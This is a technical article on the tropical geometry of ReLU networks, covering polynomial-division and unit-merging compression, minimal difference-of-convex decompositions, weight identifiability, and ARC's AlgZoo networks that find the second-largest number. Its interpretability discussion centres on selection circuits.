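Now q + d equals p everywhere except between 0 and 2. At x = 1, for example, q + d is 1.5 and p is 2. The remainder x + 1 fills this gap. The quotient has a slope of −1/2, although every slope in p and d is a whole number.

Computing the quotient exactly can take time exponential in the number of inputs, so Kordonis and Maragos also give an approximate method. They fix the number of terms in q, evaluate p − d at some sample points, and assign each point to the term of q that is largest there. They then use linear programming to raise each term as far as possible without letting it exceed p − d at any sample point, reassign the points, and repeat. Different starting assignments can lead to different answers, so they recommend trying several.

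One method compresses a layer by writing its output as a difference of two tropical polynomials and dividing each by the constant 0. Division in max-plus algebra is ordinary subtraction, so the quotient is an approximation of the original polynomial from below, with only a few terms. A sum of 100 ReLUs can become a single maxout unit, which outputs the largest of, for example, three affine functions.

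The 2023 preprint of *Revisiting Tropical Polynomial Division* compares this method with L1 pruning, which deletes the units with the smallest weights. Neither method involved retraining the network. The results for pairs are averages over all 45 pairs of classes, and the CIFAR-10 percentages refer only to the dense layer.

| Task | Parameters kept | Original error | Error after division | Error after L1 pruning |
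|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pairs of digits | 20% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 9.3% |
| MNIST, pairs of digits | 6% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 0.6% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, all ten classes | 3% | 14.2% | 42.5% | 71.7% |

The method works well for distinguishing two classes but much less well for ten. Feeding the terms into a small extra network reduced the ten-class error from 42.5% to 28.1%, about twice the original network's error. L1 pruning without retraining is also a weak baseline and did little better than guessing on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The 2025 version adds a second baseline and tests on SVHN and CIFAR-100, where Kordonis and Maragos again describe the method as competitive when very few parameters remain.

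These may be the easiest compressed networks in this literature to interpret. A network that tells 3s from 5s reduces to two maxima over three terms each, and each term is one pattern of weights over the pixels. However, the researchers introduced the comparison between 3 and 5 by subtracting one output from the other. The six terms come from fitting the layer's output, so they may not correspond to anything the original units computed. Even if the new maxima did select something, they would not show where the original network did so.

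### Merging similar units

TropNNC stays closer to the original weights because each new unit comes from a known group of old ones. For a network with a single output, it separates units by the sign of their output weights, groups similar segments, and replaces each group with its sum, as in the first example above.

Compression is harder with several outputs because they all use the same hidden units. In an example from Fotopoulos and colleagues, one unit has to replace two. The ideal merged vector is (3, 5) for the first output and (4, 2) for the second, but a single unit can produce vectors in only one direction. They give it the input vector (0.5, 0.5) and output weights of 8 and 6, which produces (4, 4) and (3, 3). In general, the merged unit starts with the average of the original units' input weights and the sum of their output weights. The algorithm then adjusts the two sets of weights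 in turn to bring the merged segments closer to the ideal ones.

The table shows test accuracy on MNIST, in percent, from two experiments. Alfarra and colleagues ran the comparison in the first two columns on LeNet, a small convolutional network. Fotopoulos and colleagues ran the other on the final linear layer of the network that Misiakos and colleagues had used.

| Units kept | Smyrnis and Maragos | Alfarra and colleagues | Misiakos and colleagues | Fotopoulos and colleagues |
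|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.60 | 98.84 | 98.54 | 98.54 |
| 50% | 95.52 | 98.71 | 97.85 | 98.49 |
| 25% | 91.04 | 98.36 | 96.69 | 98.36 |
| 10% | 92.79 | 97.99 | 96.25 | 97.96 |
| 5% | 92.93 | 94.91 | 95.17 | 97.06 |

TropNNC is clearly ahead only when 5% of the units remain, and even this comparison is loose because the experiments differ. MNIST is also so easy that we can infer little from it about harder tasks. If removing nine tenths of a layer's units lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, most of those units were redundant.

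In one of the larger, more informative experiments, Fotopoulos and colleagues used TropNNC to compress a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 from 14.7 million parameters to 5.2 million, without retraining it or using any training data. Its accuracy was almost unchanged, at 93.6%. At 3.6 million parameters, accuracy was still 93.0% with TropNNC but fell to 16.0% with CUP, which also groups similar channels but keeps one member of each group. In other tests, TropNNC roughly matched ThiNet, an older method that uses training data to find the channels that matter least to the next layer. Fotopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that TropNNC is not state of the art.

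The method did much worse on ResNet18 (11.7 million parameters), trained on the ImageNet photographs. Removing 16% of the parameters reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 59.2%. Fotopoulos and colleagues suspect that the cause is ResNet18's residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Suppose, ignoring the ReLUs, that a block multiplies one direction by 0.25 and another by −0.9. Compressing the block alone would remove the first direction because its multiplier is smaller in magnitude. But adding the input back changes the multipliers to 1.25 and 0.1, so the network could do without the second direction instead.

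### Which layers, and how large a network

The VGG network is the largest for which any of these papers gives a parameter count. The earlier methods compressed only fully connected layers. TropNNC was the first tropical method to compress convolutional layers, which it does by unrolling each filter into a row of weights.

Computation is less of an obstacle here than in the earlier cases because the methods need only one segment per unit, not the corners of the polytope. Fotopoulos and colleagues say that grouping the units takes most of the time and that this was practical at the sizes they tried, but they do not report a systematic timing study. Finding the best approximation is harder. *On Finding the Closest Zonotope to a Polytope in Hausdorff Distance* (2024), motivated partly by pruning, gives an iterative algorithm for approximating a polytope by a zonotope. Even for one hidden layer,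 questions such as how fast the output can change lead to hard problems about zonotopes. In *Open Problem* (2025), Froese, Grillo and colleagues ask whether these problems are fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the running time grows steeply only in one quantity, such as the number of inputs.

The guarantees weaken quickly with depth. Fotopoulos and colleagues prove a bound for deep networks, but it multiplies the norms of the weight matrices. If each of ten later layers can triple the length of a vector, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 590. They argue that such a worst case is very unlikely in practice.

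Language models, which have billions of parameters, are much further from what these methods have handled. They depend heavily on residual connections, where TropNNC is weakest, and many use GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU. GELU is the smaller problem, since it never differs from the ReLU by more than about 0.17 and the bound for one hidden layer can account for the difference. Kordonis and Maragos mention transformers, the architecture behind most language models, only as a direction for future work.

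### What merging does to a selection circuit

Compression can make a circuit easier to read. Suppose we take the first layer of the three-candidate network and merge units whose output weights have the same sign and whose segments end within 1.5 of each other. ReLU(x2) then merges with ReLU(−x3), and ReLU(−x2) with ReLU(x3), while ReLU(x1 − x2) stays as it is. Each pair is √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Summing the vectors gives

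k = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x3) − ReLU(x3 − x2))

The last two inner terms add up to x2 − x3, so the function is unchanged, but the network now has three first-layer units instead of five. In the max-plus form, the common part C shrinks to x2 + max(x2, x3), and F has four terms that matter instead of ten.

This merge is harmless, but the error bound still allows an error of 2 for inputs of length at most 1, because it treats the positive and negative polynomials separately and ignores the cancellation between their errors. In the smaller network, ReLU(x2 − x3) and ReLU(x3 − x2) together only carry the difference x2 − x3 to the next layer, where candidates 2 and 3 are actually compared, although the two units look like they make the comparison themselves.

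Merging can also destroy selection. The argmax circuit described earlier tests each candidate d by adding up ReLU(x_j − x_d) over all its rivals j. With three candidates, the two units that test the same candidate have the same output weight, and their segments again end √2 apart. The Hausdorff distance is also the same for either merge, about 0.71. Merging the two units that test candidate 3 gives

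ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2x3)

This is zero whenever candidate 3's score is at least the average of its rivals' scores. For the scores 1.25, 2.00 and 1.75, merging all three pairs in this way makes the circuit select both candidate 2 and candidate 3. If the candidates' contents are 7, −3 and 4, the circuit outputs −3 + 4 = 1 instead of −3.

The two merges had identical distances, but only one preserved the function. The merged argmax circuit still works when only one candidate scores above the average, so accuracy might hardly fall if the test data rarely contain inputs where more than one does.

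Preserving decision boundaries would protect the choice between output classes, which we already know the classifier makes, but not a choice between candidates within one class, such as candidates 1 and 2 in the three-candidate network.

The published experiments measure accuracy, parameter count and computation, so they don't show whether a selection circuit would survive compression. A direct test would take a trained network with a known selection circuit, compress it in stages, and at each stage repeat the interventions on scores and contents that identify selection. The test inputs should include many near-ties between scores. Comparing the results with those from ordinary pruning to the same size would show whether using the polytopes helps preserve the circuit.

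To test separately whether compression makes the circuit more legible, researchers who do not know where it is could try to find it in both the original and the compressed network. They should also examine compressed networks that perform no selection, since merging can produce units that only appear to compare values.

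## Minimal decompositions and recovering weights from behaviour

Pruning simplifies a network by changing it. You can also simplify the network's max-plus description without changing the network, by looking for the smallest pair of tropical polynomials whose difference is the network's function. Some functions have exactly one such pair, whichever network computes them. Mathematicians have also studied how to recover a network's weights from its function. Their results show how much of a network's procedure you can infer from its behaviour.

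### Shared excess

Every piecewise linear function f has infinitely many decompositions f = g − h into convex functions, because you can add any convex piecewise linear function φ to both g and h. In the three-candidate network, the recurrence gave a decomposition in which g and h share a large convex term, C. The creases of C appear in both polynomials although the network's function does not bend there, so an interpretable decomposition should have no such shared term to remove. *Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions* (Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich, 2024) calls a decomposition reduced if it has no such term, ignoring affine functions, which you can always move between g and h.

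A reduced decomposition can still be larger than necessary. Tran and Wang (2022), in *Minimal Representations of Tropical Rational Functions*, give two decompositions of the function max(0, min(x, y)):

max(x, 0) + max(y, 0) − max(x, y, 0)

max(x + y, x, y) − max(x, y)

For the input (2, 5), both decompositions give 7 − 5 = 2. Neither has a shared part to cancel, but the two parts of the first have four and three linear pieces, while those of the second have three and two. They also suggest different procedures, since the first looks like two thresholds corrected by a joint comparison of x, y and 0, and the second contains no such comparison. You therefore can't safely infer a procedure from an arbitrary decomposition.

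A decomposition is minimal if no other decomposition reduces one piece count without increasing the other. The first decomposition is not minimal, because the second has fewer pieces on one count and no more on the other.

### Balancing the creases

Tran and Wang find small decompositions by giving each crease a weight. The size of the weight is the length of the change in gradient across the crease, and its sign is positive where the function bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. For example, max(0, min(x, y)) has three creases that start at the origin. Those along (1, 0) and (0, 1) have weight 1, and the one along (1, 1) has weight −√2. Multiplying each crease's unit direction vector by its weight and adding the results gives (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1, 1) = (0, 0). The creases of every piecewise linear function balance in this way, and any balanced set of weighted creases determines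 a function up to an affine term.

A convex function has only positive weights, so g must include the two upward creases. These add up to (1, 1), so they don't balance. The simplest way to balance them is to add one crease in the direction (−1, −1) with weight √2, which gives g = max(x + y, x, y). h needs the same extra crease, so that the two cancel, and also the diagonal crease where f bends downwards. Together these form the line x = y, so h = max(x, y). This pair is the smaller of the two decompositions above.

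With one variable, no repair is needed. The upward bends go into g and the downward bends into h, and this is the only minimal decomposition. For example, the function that clips x to the range from 0 to 1 is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Tran and Wang prove that, for functions of two variables whose creases all start at one point, adding a single crease always gives a minimal decomposition. Brandenburg and colleagues cite this decomposition as the unique minimal one, but Tran and Wang warn that there may be others, and an example confirms this. Suppose the upward creases, multiplied by their weights, are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the downward ones are (½, 1) and (½, −1). Adding a crease (−1, 0) gives parts with four and three pieces. Strengthening (0, 1) to (0, 2) and (−1, −1) to (−2, −2) also balances g, but gives parts with three and four pieces, so each decomposition has fewer pieces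 than the other in one part and more in the other part.

For three or more variables, Tran and Wang suggested balancing the creases around each place where they meet and gluing the resulting polygons into a polytope. Brandenburg and colleagues found a function of three variables whose polygons don't fit together. They know of no finite procedure guaranteed to find a minimal decomposition. They also leave open whether the number of pieces in g and h can always stay polynomial in the number of inputs and pieces of f.

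### Decompositions as points of a polyhedron

If you decide in advance where g and h may bend, the problem has finitely many unknowns, the weights of g on each permitted wall. The weights must balance, be nonnegative so that g is convex, and be at least as large as the weights of f so that h = g − f is convex. These conditions are all linear, so the possible decompositions form a polyhedron.

Suppose we allow bends wherever two of x, y and 0 are equal, which gives six rays from the origin. For max(0, min(x, y)), the polyhedron then has exactly two corners, which are the two decompositions above. The edge joining them contains their mixtures. The halfway mixture is still reduced, but its parts have five and four pieces, so it is worse than either end. Every other point of the polyhedron is a mixture with some convex function added to both parts.

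Brandenburg and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The reduced decompositions are exactly the points on bounded faces, and the minimal ones are always corners. So you can find a minimal decomposition among those with the permitted bends by listing the corners and counting the pieces in each.

The polyhedron may have many corners. A quicker method is to minimise the total weight of g by linear programming, which always gives a reduced decomposition. The decompositions in the example have total weights 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41 and 4, so this method finds the smaller one. The result is certain to be minimal if the polyhedron has only one corner, but if there are several, the decomposition with the lowest total weight may not have the fewest pieces.

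The linear program also needs a list of walls. If a function bends only where the order of n scores changes, there are n!(n − 1)/2 possible walls, or about 16 million for ten scores. A result that Brandenburg and colleagues use for optimisation problems makes the program much smaller. Such a function is determined by its values at the 2^n inputs where every score is 0 or 1. It is convex exactly when these values are submodular, meaning that changing a score from 0 to 1 never adds more when more of the other scores are already 1. Ten scores give 1,024 values and 11,520 inequalities, which a computer can handle easily, but thirty scores give over a billion values.

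Choosing the walls badly can exclude the best answer. Brandenburg and colleagues give an example that amounts to

max(0, min(x, y, (x + y)/3)) = max(x + y, x, y) − max(x, y, 2(x + y)/3)

Both parts on the right bend along x = y where x and y are negative, although the function is flat there. You would not find this decomposition if you allowed bends only along the function's creases, extended to full lines.

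### When there is only one minimal decomposition

Brandenburg and colleagues identify three important cases in which the minimal decomposition is unique, up to affine terms:

- If f is convex, g is f itself and h is affine.
- If a network with one hidden layer computes f, g collects the units with positive output weights and h those with negative ones, after you combine units that bend along the same hyperplane.
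- If f is the k-th largest of several numbers, g is the sum of the k largest and h the sum of the k − 1 largest. For the second largest of 7, 4 and 5, this gives 12 − 7 = 5.

In all three cases, g bends only where f bends upwards, and h bends only where f bends downwards. A decomposition with this property is the only minimal one, regardless of which walls are allowed.

The three-candidate network falls under the first case, since max(x1, x2, x3) − x3 is convex. Its minimal decomposition is a triangle and a single point. C no longer appears, and finding the decomposition doesn't require knowing about it. The polynomial F has 16 walls, so the linear program has 16 unknown weights. It sets the weights to zero on the eight walls where only carrying units switch. It leaves the other eight weights at √2, and their walls join to form the three walls between pairs of candidates.

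This method is impractical for the chain that compares twenty scores, because F has 5.5 million terms. But if you suspect that the function bends only where the order of the scores changes, you can evaluate it at the 2^20 (about a million) inputs whose scores are all 0 or 1. The maximum is easy to recognise from these values because it is 0 when every score is 0 and 1 otherwise.

Removing the shared part matters because the excess can itself look like selection. Take the median of x, y and 0. A standard construction extends each upward crease to a full line, which gives

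g = max(x, y) + max(x, 0) + max(y, 0) and h = 2·max(x, y, 0)

Here the shared part is max(x, y, 0), which corresponds to the triangle for three candidates. The construction included an extra copy of this triangle on both sides, and subtracting it leaves max(x + y, x, y) − max(x, y, 0), the unique minimal decomposition.

The cancellation works because of an identity that Tran and Wang give for a different purpose:

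max(x, y) + max(x, 0) + max(y, 0) = max(x, y, 0) + max(x + y, x, y)

The left side has three pairwise comparisons and the right side has two joint maxima, but both have the same hexagon as their polytope. So even a unique polytope can be split into simpler shapes in several ways. If a network made three unrelated comparisons, a detector that searched its polytope for triangles would still find one. Tran and Wang point out that finding such splits is also NP-hard for two or more variables. They count the left side as simpler and ask whether the simplest split is always unique. *Minimum volumes of tropical rational functions* (2024) shows that it isn't.

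None of the three cases where the decomposition is unique covers a complete selection circuit, which outputs the winner's content. As candidate 1 overtakes a rival with lower content, the output rises from the rival's content to candidate 1's and then levels off, so it bends first upwards and then downwards. You could still compute a reduced decomposition for a small circuit, but it might be one of several.

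### Recovering weights from behaviour

Suppose you can evaluate a network at any input but can't see its weights. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed in *Reverse-engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) how to reconstruct the weights of some networks from the shape of their creases. A small example shows how this works:

f(x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1)

The gradient changes along three creases in the plane. Two are straight, one running up x = 0 from (0, 1) and the other running right along y = 0 from (1, 0). The third comes up along x = 1, turns at (1, 0) to run diagonally to (0, 1), and turns again to run left along y = 1. A first-layer unit switches along a straight line, so the crease with turns must belong to a later layer. It turns where it meets the lines x = 0 and y = 0, which therefore belong to first-layer units. The changes in gradient then give the weights.

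You can't determine the order of the units in a layer or the scale of each unit's weights, however many inputs you try. For example, doubling the weights and bias going into a unit and halving the weights coming out doesn't change the network's output, since ReLU(2t)/2 = ReLU(t). Neither ambiguity matters much for finding selection, because reordering or rescaling units leaves their roles the same.

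Changes to the weights other than reordering and rescaling units can also preserve the function, so researchers later studied when these two are the only ones. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved that networks with no other such changes exist when the layers never get wider from input to output, with a technical restriction on the weights. Grigsby and colleagues (2023) covered the case where every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, show that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of weights that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. Open means that sufficiently small changes to any weights in the set stay inside it.

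They also count the independent ways the function can vary, which is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output has 25 weights and biases and six hidden units, so its function can vary in 19 independent ways.

This is weaker than the title may suggest, because "most" refers to architectures and the open set might be a small part of all possible weights. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of networks whose weights can vary continuously in other ways without changing the function, although no smaller version of the architecture computes it. So even a network without spare units can have weights that its behaviour does not determine.

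Grillo and Montúfar also show that for most architectures there is an open set of networks whose functions no shallower network with generic weights can compute, however wide it is. Generic weights are those that satisfy no special exact relations. Their result is compatible with the theorem by Brunck and colleagues that every ReLU network has an exact equivalent with two hidden layers, because those equivalents can rely on exact cancellations, which a small random change to the weights would destroy. This is mildly reassuring, since training is unlikely to produce such exact relations by chance. But a trained network only has to approximate its target, and the result is not specifically about the maximum.

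### Two routes to the same function

Behaviour does not determine the weights of the three-candidate network. Its second hidden layer has only one unit, so the theorem that Grillo and Montúfar proved does not apply to it. Here is a different network:

a = ReLU(x2 − x3), p = ReLU(x1 − x3), q = ReLU(x3 − x1)

output = ReLU(p − q − a) + ReLU(a)

The original network first compares candidates 1 and 2, then compares the winner with candidate 3. The new network first compares candidates 2 and 3, then compares the winner with candidate 1. For the scores (2, 5, 1), a is 4, p is 1 and q is 0, so the output is 0 + 4 = 4, the same as before. The two networks give the same output on every input and have the same triangle as their minimal description. But switching off the first comparison removes candidate 1 from the original network and candidate 2 from the new one.

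Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, describe all the changes that preserve a ReLU network's function. Some stay within one layer, such as replacing one unit with three:

ReLU(2x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x) + ReLU(−2x) + 1

Others change the depth. For instance, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), which takes two hidden layers, equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which takes one.

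Zhang and Bölcskei translate networks into formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1. Apart from some degenerate cases, two networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when a finite series of logical rewrites turns one formula into the other. When you write out one of the axioms in ReLU terms, it becomes

y + ReLU(x − y) = x + ReLU(y − x)

These are two of the earlier formulas for max(x, y), so choosing between them is one of the basic symmetries of ReLU networks. The theorem does not give a fast test for whether two networks agree, a problem that Stargalla and colleagues proved to be hard.

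### Parameters that give the same classifier

Often you know only the labels a network gives some data, and these constrain its weights even less. Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar (2024), in *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, group parameters by the labels they produce. Their simplest example is the linear classifier sign(a + sx) on the points −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Five lines divide the plane of possible values (a, s) into ten cones, and all the parameters in a cone give the same labels.

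The same work extends this to classifiers given by the sign of a difference of tropical polynomials, where the parameters that fit the data can fall into separate groups. For example, suppose a classifier uses the sign of the maximum of two affine functions, and must label −1 and 1 positive and 0 negative. Both functions must be negative at 0, so neither can be positive at both −1 and 1, and each must be positive at one of them. Swapping the two functions gives the same classifier, but changing the parameters continuously from one arrangement to the other mislabels a point along the way. Two training runs could therefore end in different groups and still produce the same classifier.

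*Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* gives an exact test for whether one hidden layer is enough, for networks with rational weights and no biases. The test extends each crease to a full hyperplane and checks whether the slope changes by the same amount everywhere along it. A sum of thresholds passes, and max(x, y, 0) fails. The test could serve as a first filter for joint comparisons, although cancellation can hide them. For example, max(x, y, 0) and max(x + y, x, y) each fail, but their sum passes because it equals the sum of three pairwise maxima.

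The same paper also describes the "ReLU fan" of a network, which records part of how the network computes its output. The fan includes the creases of every hidden unit as well as those of the output. In one example, the first-layer units are ReLU(y), ReLU(−y) and ReLU(x − y), and the output is max(x, y, 0). The fan has five rays, but the output bends on only three of them. On one of the other two, the bends of two first-layer units cancel, and on the other, the second-layer unit is off. Finding these two rays requires the weights, which interpretability researchers usually have.

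In the two three-candidate networks, hidden creases are partial evidence of the order of the comparisons. The original network has a unit that switches along the whole plane x1 = x2, even where candidate 3 has the highest score and the output does not bend. The other network has a unit that switches along the whole plane x2 = x3, even where candidate 1 has the highest score. However, p and q also switch along the whole plane x1 = x3, and they only carry the difference between those two scores to the next layer. Distinguishing a comparison from a pair of carrying units still requires changing the units' outputs and seeing which candidate drops out.

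## A trained network that finds the second-largest number

People or computer searches designed the selection circuits examined so far, so none of them shows what training produces. *AlgZoo* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, published as a challenge to interpretability researchers. One family of these networks is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers fully explained a network from this family with 10 parameters and more or less explained one with 32, but only partly explained one with 432.

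### The networks

Each network in the family is recurrent, which means that it reads the numbers x0, x1, … one at a time and applies the same weights at every step. With d hidden units and a list of n numbers, it computes

h(t+1) = ReLU(W·h(t) + u·x(t)), starting from h(0) = 0

logits = V·h(n)

The network outputs n logits, one for each position in the list, and its answer is the position with the largest logit. For the list 3, 9, 5, 7, the right answer is position 3, counting from 0. The network has no biases, so its parameters are the d weights in u, the d² in W and the nd in V, for a total of d + d² + nd.

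| Hidden units, list length | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of a hand-built version | Most activation patterns possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 99.99% | 100% | 6 |
| 4, 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | 140 |
| 16, 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 hidden units) | about 6 × 10^32 |

The accuracies are for lists of numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. ARC's researchers designed the hand-built versions after studying the trained ones.

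Written out step by step, the network is an ordinary ReLU network with n hidden layers that share their weights and each take in one more number. The layer-by-layer method for bounding regions therefore gives the last column. Without biases, every unit switches along a hyperplane through the origin. After the first number there are two patterns, one for each sign of x0. With four hidden units, the second number splits each half-plane into at most five sectors, and the third splits each sector into at most 14 pieces, for a total of at most 2 × 5 × 14 = 140 regions.

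### Predicting accuracy from the weights

ARC has an unusually strict standard for explaining a network. An explanation must yield a "mechanistic estimate", a prediction of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights rather than from examples of its behaviour. Winer (2026) concedes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The usual rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the whole network or in any part of it.

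The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would count only those hundred inputs as 1 and keep its estimate of 0 for the rest, unless it found a reason in the weights for the output to be 1.

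Random sampling is also the benchmark. ARC conjectures that, for any network, some mechanistic method given a suitable explanation of the network's structure can do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. If the method has enough time to run the network 1/ε² times, its squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output. For the 432-parameter network and ε = 0.01, that is enough time for 10,000 runs. Each run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so the total is about 29 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Sampling would typically miss the true accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, and the mechanistic estimate has to be as close.

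A method could also pass by luck, or because someone put the answer into the explanation. ARC therefore suggests adding noise to the AlgZoo networks' weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies.

A more demanding measure, surprise accounting, counts the bits of coincidence that an explanation leaves unexplained or that must be checked by brute force. Checking the sign of a weight adds one bit, and checking that two numbers agree to within one part in 2^11 adds 11. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is at most the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. That number is hard to measure, but it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

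### Two numbers

In the smallest network, call the hidden units A and B. ARC's researchers first rescaled the units so that x enters A with weight +1 and B with weight −1. After the first number, A = ReLU(x0) and B = ReLU(−x0). The two units therefore carry x0 forward in the same way as the pairs of carrying units in the three-candidate network. After the second number they become

A′ = ReLU(x1 − aA + bB)

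B′ = ReLU(−x1 + cA − eB)

ARC gives ranges for the trained recurrent weights, not exact values: a and e are between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1. The answer depends on the second logit minus the first, which is Δ = qB′ − pA′ with p and q positive. Δ should be positive when x0 is larger, because position 1 then holds the second-largest number. Substituting A = x0 and B = 0 gives three regions for positive x0:

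| Where x1 lies | Units on | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Above c·x0 | A′ | p(a·x0 − x1) |
| Between a·x0 and c·x0 | A′ and B′ | (pa + qc)·x0 − (p + q)·x1 |
| Below a·x0 | B′ | q(c·x0 − x1) |

The answer is always right in the top and bottom rows because a is at most 1 and c is at least 1. In the middle region, which contains the line x0 = x1, the answer is always right only if pa + qc = p + q. These two sums differ by about one part in 2^11 in the trained network. When x0 is negative, there are three more regions, with b and e in place of c and a, and the two sums are again nearly equal.

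The error rate follows from this mismatch. Where both units are on, the slope of the network's decision boundary differs from 1 by about 1/2^11, so the boundary makes an angle of about 1/2^12 radians with the line x0 = x1. The two middle regions together give an error angle of about 1/2^11 radians out of a full turn of 2π, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists to find the error.

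The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing the coefficients in the outer regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. The 4 bits look unnecessary, since those comparisons follow from the sizes already checked. ARC's researchers think 40 bits is plausibly no more than the optimization needed in training, so they consider the network fully understood.

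In the hand-built version, every weight is 1 or −1. For the list 2, 5, the hidden units are (2, 0) after the first number and (3, 0) after the second. The logits are 3 and −3, so the network correctly chooses position 0. For any list x0, x1, A′ = ReLU(x1 − x0) and B′ = ReLU(x0 − x1), and the logits are x1 − x0 and x0 − x1.

These logits are linear. The perfect network contains four ReLU operations, two of which compare the candidates, yet its output has no creases and its Newton polytope is a single point. The trained network's function has six regions only because its weights differ slightly from the perfect network's, so for two numbers the regions reflect imperfect training and not the comparison. The choice happens afterward, when someone picks the larger logit.

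With three or more numbers, the network's output must be a nonlinear function of the list. The lists (0, 4, −2) and (0, −2, 4) both have their second-largest number at position 0. A linear network that got both right would also choose position 0 for the list halfway between them, (0, 1, 1), but position 0 has the smallest number in that list.

### Three numbers

Checking every region of the 32-parameter network separately would still be feasible, but ARC's researchers don't count that as an adequate explanation. They used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The hand-built network for two numbers has an exact symmetry. Reversing the sign of both inputs swaps the values of A and B and also swaps the logits, so the three regions for negative x0 follow from the three for positive x0.

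Notes by George Robinson and Jacob Hilton contain the full analysis. Hilton's notes give two mechanistic estimates that rely on different symmetries and amounts of computation. ARC says the estimates roughly match the efficiency of sampling. It considers the network more or less fully understood, although it is less sure of this than for the smallest network. The explanation covers regions and symmetries of the whole network, and the published summary does not describe what each of the four neurons does.

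This is the largest network in the collection that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand. It is also about the largest whose regions can be checked. Its 432 parameters take 13,824 bits to store at 32 bits each, so an explanation that used even one bit for each of 14,000 regions would be longer than the weights themselves.

### Ten numbers

For the largest of the three networks, ARC's researchers instead looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. They found five among the sixteen. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate circuit. With the approximate weights rounded to whole numbers, the updates are

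n2′ = ReLU(n2 + n4)

n4′ = ReLU(x − n2 − n4)

The sum n2 + n4 is the largest number so far, or 0 if all have been negative. When a new number x arrives, n2 becomes the old maximum and n4 becomes the amount, if any, by which x exceeds it, so their sum is the new maximum. The trained network thus compares each new number with the current maximum, applying the earlier identity max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) once per step.

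Three more neurons build on these two:

n6′ = ReLU(n2 − x)

n7′ = ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)

n1′ = ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)

Neuron 7 gives the gap between the maximum and the newest number. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the newest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. For the list 3, 9, 5, 7, the rounded weights give:

| After reading | n2 | n4 | n6 | n7 | n1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
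| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, neuron 7 is 2 because the maximum, 9, exceeds 7 by 2. Neuron 6 is also 2, so leaving out the 5 makes no difference. Neuron 1 is 0, so leaving out the 9 reduces the maximum to 7. A set of these "leave-one-out" maxima identifies the largest number, because only removing that number changes the maximum. The smallest of these maxima is the second-largest number. The extra 0 in each maximum matters only when the second-largest of the ten numbers is negative, which happens for 11 in 1,024 random lists.

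The hand-built version with 99% accuracy uses 22 neurons to compute all ten leave-one-out maxima. The trained network may work differently. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC's researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones.

They also did not account for the errors from rounding the weights, which can build up. If the four recurrent weights between neurons 2 and 4 were 0.98 in size instead of 1, the stored maximum would shrink by 2% at every step, and a 10 at the start of the list would count as only about 8.3 by the end. An error this large could easily reverse a close comparison. A mechanistic estimate must predict how often this happens, and ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

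### Attempts since January 2026

ARC also posted *AlgZoo* on the discussion site LessWrong, where readers took up the challenge. One commenter studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the signals they receive from the previous hidden state are well approximated by

α(δ)·M + β(δ)·max(S, 0)

M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and the coefficients depend on δ, how many steps ago M appeared. The fit explained 99.2% of the variance overall, and about 95% for some subsets. Leave-one-out maxima should have this form, since each equals M unless M is the number left out, when it equals S or 0. The formula therefore supports ARC's reading of neurons 1, 6 and 7 and suggests that neuron 8 may be similar. But the formula comes from fitting activations, and the commenter could only partly explain how the weights produce it and did not know how the network tracks the position of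 the second-largest number.

In another set of comments, Keane found that the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, so its angle indicates how long ago a number arrived. The output weights convert the angle into a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, helps distinguish lists where the largest number comes first from lists where the second-largest does.

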